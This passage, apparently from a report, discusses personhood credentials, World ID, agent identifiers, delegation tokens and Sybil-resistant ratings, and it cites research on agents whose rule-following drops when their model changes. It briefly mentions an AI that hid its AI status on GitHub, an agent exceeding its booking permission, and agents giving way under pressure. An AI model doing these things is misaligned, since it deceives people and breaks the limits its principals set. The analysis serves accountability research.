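Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single organisation decides who can take part. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, so one person could open five accounts on a site that accepts five issuers. That is still a much tighter limit than a phone check, which lets an attacker buy as many accounts as they like for about 10 cents each.

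Using a separate pseudonym on each marketplace protects a person's privacy, but it also allows whitewashing, because a seller banned from one marketplace looks like a newcomer at the next. Marketplaces could share one pseudonym for each person, but they could then track that person across sites.

### World ID

The best-known scheme of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A spherical camera called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that the person is unique before they receive a World ID. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI when they wrote *Personhood credentials*, which states that it does not endorse World ID.

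World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and about 13 million by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The company's figure for April 2026 was 17.9 million, including roughly 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, so a platform that accepted only World ID would exclude almost everyone. The company's app had nearly 40 million users in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*, but most had not verified that they were unique.

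In October 2026, World began offering its checks to businesses that use Zoom. The software compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and the video feed (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the person's video. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend it to 30 days. After 30 days, it is better evidence of who once used the account than of who is on camera. Two of the first partners, Pantera Capital and Bain Capital (through its crypto arm), had invested in World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

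Regulators have objected to the scans and to the way World recruits people. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 for a similar reason. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also restricted the project, though Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had lifted their restrictions.

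The company told Fortune that it stores no personal or biometric data and that verification information stays on the user's phone. This addresses some of the concern about data leaks, but not the complaint that payments made people's consent invalid. Any issuer that has to recognise a returning applicant must keep something derived from the first scan, even if it is encrypted or split up. People cannot change their irises the way they can change a stolen password. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, warns that the technology could create a critical vulnerability, particularly in the hands of an adversary.

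### Identifiers and signatures for AI agents

Agents can't prove who they are the way people do. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a person logs in with something they are, have or know, and has one body that is hard to copy. An agent can have many identical copies. It may also respond to the same request in different ways, so others cannot recognise it by its behaviour.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID contains a number for the system and a number for the instance. It can also include or link to information such as safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

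Suppose an agent creates 50 others to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company records the ID of each agent that calls, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent, then ask the company that runs it for the user's name. But a user can avoid being traced by running agents without IDs on their own computer, or by copying instructions into a new session by hand, which breaks the links. An ID also helps only where a service asks for one. Kai Gritun, an AI whose GitHub profile did not say it was one, could have left out its ID.

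Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs for agents, mainly where agents can have a large effect, such as by moving money or contacting people. They think services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much those agents can do.

Any program can claim to be a well-known company's shopping agent. Signed agent traffic protects an agent's ID against this kind of copying. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software signs each request with the secret key, and the receiving site checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not prove that the operator is honest, and anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

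Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). With such a system, a shop can let in recognised shopping agents and still block other automated traffic.

### Delegation from a person to an agent

Many AI agents now act online as if they were their users, so a website can't tell whether the person or the software did something. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation instead, where the agent gets its own access token, a digital pass that identifies both the user who gave permission and the agent that received it. A token can also limit what the agent may do. Maria's travel-booking agent might have a token to book one hotel room for up to $200 a night. If it books ten rooms, the records show that the agent exceeded Maria's instructions.

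Delegation becomes harder to verify when agents pass tasks to other agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it. If Maria's agent uses a price-comparison agent that cannot prove whom it represents, and that agent uses a third to make the booking, the hotel cannot reliably trace the request back to Maria.

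Payment systems need especially strong proof of permission. *Provable Authority* reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates recording what the user has authorised. Each mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the transaction, so if someone changes the price from $40 to $400, the fingerprint no longer matches. An attacker might still try to reuse a valid mandate, and researchers have proposed a check that makes each one work only once. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol that standardises how agents check out. These systems help show that a buyer agreed to a purchase, but they don't show whether the product is good.

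Standards for people's credentials are more developed than those for agents' credentials. The World Wide Web Consortium has published a standard for digital versions of documents such as driving licences, and Adler and colleagues report that British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one they propose. For agents, researchers have proposed extensions to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites use for logins. The Agent-to-Agent protocol standardises how agents authenticate themselves and request broad permissions, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, but they may still not know which system it is or who runs it.

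In March 2026, World extended its scheme to agents by introducing AgentKit, which lets them act on behalf of verified people, Biometric Update reported. In April, Axios reported that the login company Okta and the web-hosting company Vercel were working with World on tools to check that a real person had approved an AI system's action.

A victim may be unable to sue the person behind an agent, even if that person has been verified. Adler and colleagues point out that a lawsuit requires the person's name, which a personhood credential hides. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

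### Counting 1,000 agents as one principal

Linking agents to people can greatly reduce the effect of a Sybil attack. Suppose 40 customers have rated a map service, with an average of 60 out of 100. The service's owner also runs 1,000 agents, and each of them gives it 100. If the platform counts every agent, the average becomes

(40 × 60 + 1,000 × 100)/1,040 ≈ 98.

Now suppose that every agent must present a proof from its principal's personhood credential. The owner's 1,000 agents all produce the same pseudonym, so the platform can combine their ratings into one. The average is then

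(40 × 60 + 100)/41 ≈ 61.

The platform can tell that the 1,000 agents have the same owner, but not who the owner is. If it accepts credentials from five issuers and the owner has one from each, the owner counts as five people and the average rises to about 64.

The owner would need top ratings from 120 different people (40 × 30/10) to reach 90. Ratings from 120 separate wallets would cost about 32 cents in total at the fees that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base. If each person can hold only one credential, the cost of the attack depends mainly on what 120 people would charge to take part.

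Counting by principal discards some information from honest users. A company whose agents have bought from the map service 1,000 times knows more about it than someone who bought once, yet both get the same weight. If a platform lets companies act as principals, a person can also get around the limit by registering ten companies and getting ten votes.

### Rented and stolen credentials

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if a service doesn't limit how many accounts someone can verify with one credential. People would verify accounts and hand them over for AI to run, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. A limit of one account per service makes each rented credential less useful, and regular checks force the renter to go back to the credential's holder.

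Chan and colleagues suggest in *IDs for AI Systems* that people may also hesitate to lend an agent's ID because the borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation. But this would not deter someone who has no reputation to protect on that platform. A person who never plans to use an agent marketplace loses nothing if banned from it, and separate pseudonyms keep the ban from affecting their accounts elsewhere. World's experience suggests that such people might lend an ID for little money, since gifts of cryptocurrency helped persuade people to let a company scan their eyes.

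World can ask a holder for a new selfie, which should stop a thief who has only the holder's phone but would not stop a holder who is paid to take the selfie. Frequent checks also defeat much of the purpose of an agent, which is to act while its principal is busy.

### Exclusion and the power of issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A platform that required a government credential would shut many of them out. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional, at least for basic services.

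An optional credential can still put pressure on people who lack one. Adler and colleagues expect honest principals to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. An honest refugee without a passport would then look suspicious too. Accepting other kinds of issuer, including groups whose members vouch for newcomers, could help, but each issuer a platform adds lets every attacker open one more account.

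An issuer could still abuse its power even if privacy protections limit what it learns. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Any issuer could secretly create credentials for people who do not exist, and these would pass cryptographic checks. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. These measures would work better against a small issuer than a dominant one, because a platform could not drop the dominant issuer without losing most of its users.

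Websites can also track people through their browsers, whatever credential they use, and a dishonest site could pretend to need a photograph of someone's passport to renew a credential. Agent IDs create a further risk because an agent that shops for someone for years leaves a detailed record of what that person buys. Advertisers could use that record to target the agent, and a government could force the company that runs the agent to name the user.

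### Changes behind an unchanged identifier

An identifier can outlast the agent that earned its reputation. Researchers disagree about when a changed agent is still the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent as its identity, memory and code, and lets it move to a new model without becoming a different agent. *IDs for AI Systems* gives a system a new number when its model changes or someone trains it further. A victim seeking compensation needs the lasting identity, because it leads to the principal. A client predicting how well the agent will work also needs to know about the new model.

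In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a principal replaces only an agent's model. They gave three models the same description of a rule-following office assistant, the same memories of resisting pressure and the same rules. Each agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose what to do in a workplace scenario. The researchers then challenged its choice.

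All the agents expressed a strong commitment to the rules every time. After the challenge, they followed the rules 97.1 per cent of the time with Gemma 4, 94.5 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 93.8 per cent with GLM 5.3 Flash. Running the same model again changed its result by less than one percentage point. Switching from Gemma to GLM more than doubled the share of violations, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not significant.

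These figures come from 96 multiple-choice scenarios, and an AI model judged the answers. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely statistically significant, and Kang and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The size of the effect could be very different in other work. But asking the agents about their commitment would clearly not have revealed any change.

A long record can hide such a change from clients. Suppose an agent has broken the rules in 30 of 1,000 jobs, and its principal then switches to a model that breaks them 6 per cent of the time. After another 100 jobs, the agent will have about 36 violations in 1,100 jobs, so its overall rate will have risen only from 3 to about 3.3 per cent, although its current rate has doubled.

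An agent can also lose its assigned identity by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that went back to their model's default identity when the software stopped repeating the assigned one, although the conversation could appear to continue normally.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a change of model should cancel the earlier evidence and trigger new tests. This requires a way to detect the change, since a principal with a good record has a reason not to report it. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) specifies a signed reputation record with an expiry date, so the record expires whether or not anyone reports a change. A short expiry period limits how long an outdated record can mislead clients, but it also forces honest agents to keep proving themselves.

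A change of instructions is even harder to handle than a change of model. A principal can rewrite instructions in seconds, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that a trustworthy agent may faithfully carry out malicious orders. If every edit cancelled an agent's record, few agents would keep one for long, but if the record survived edits, a principal could earn a good reputation with honest instructions and then replace them with malicious ones.
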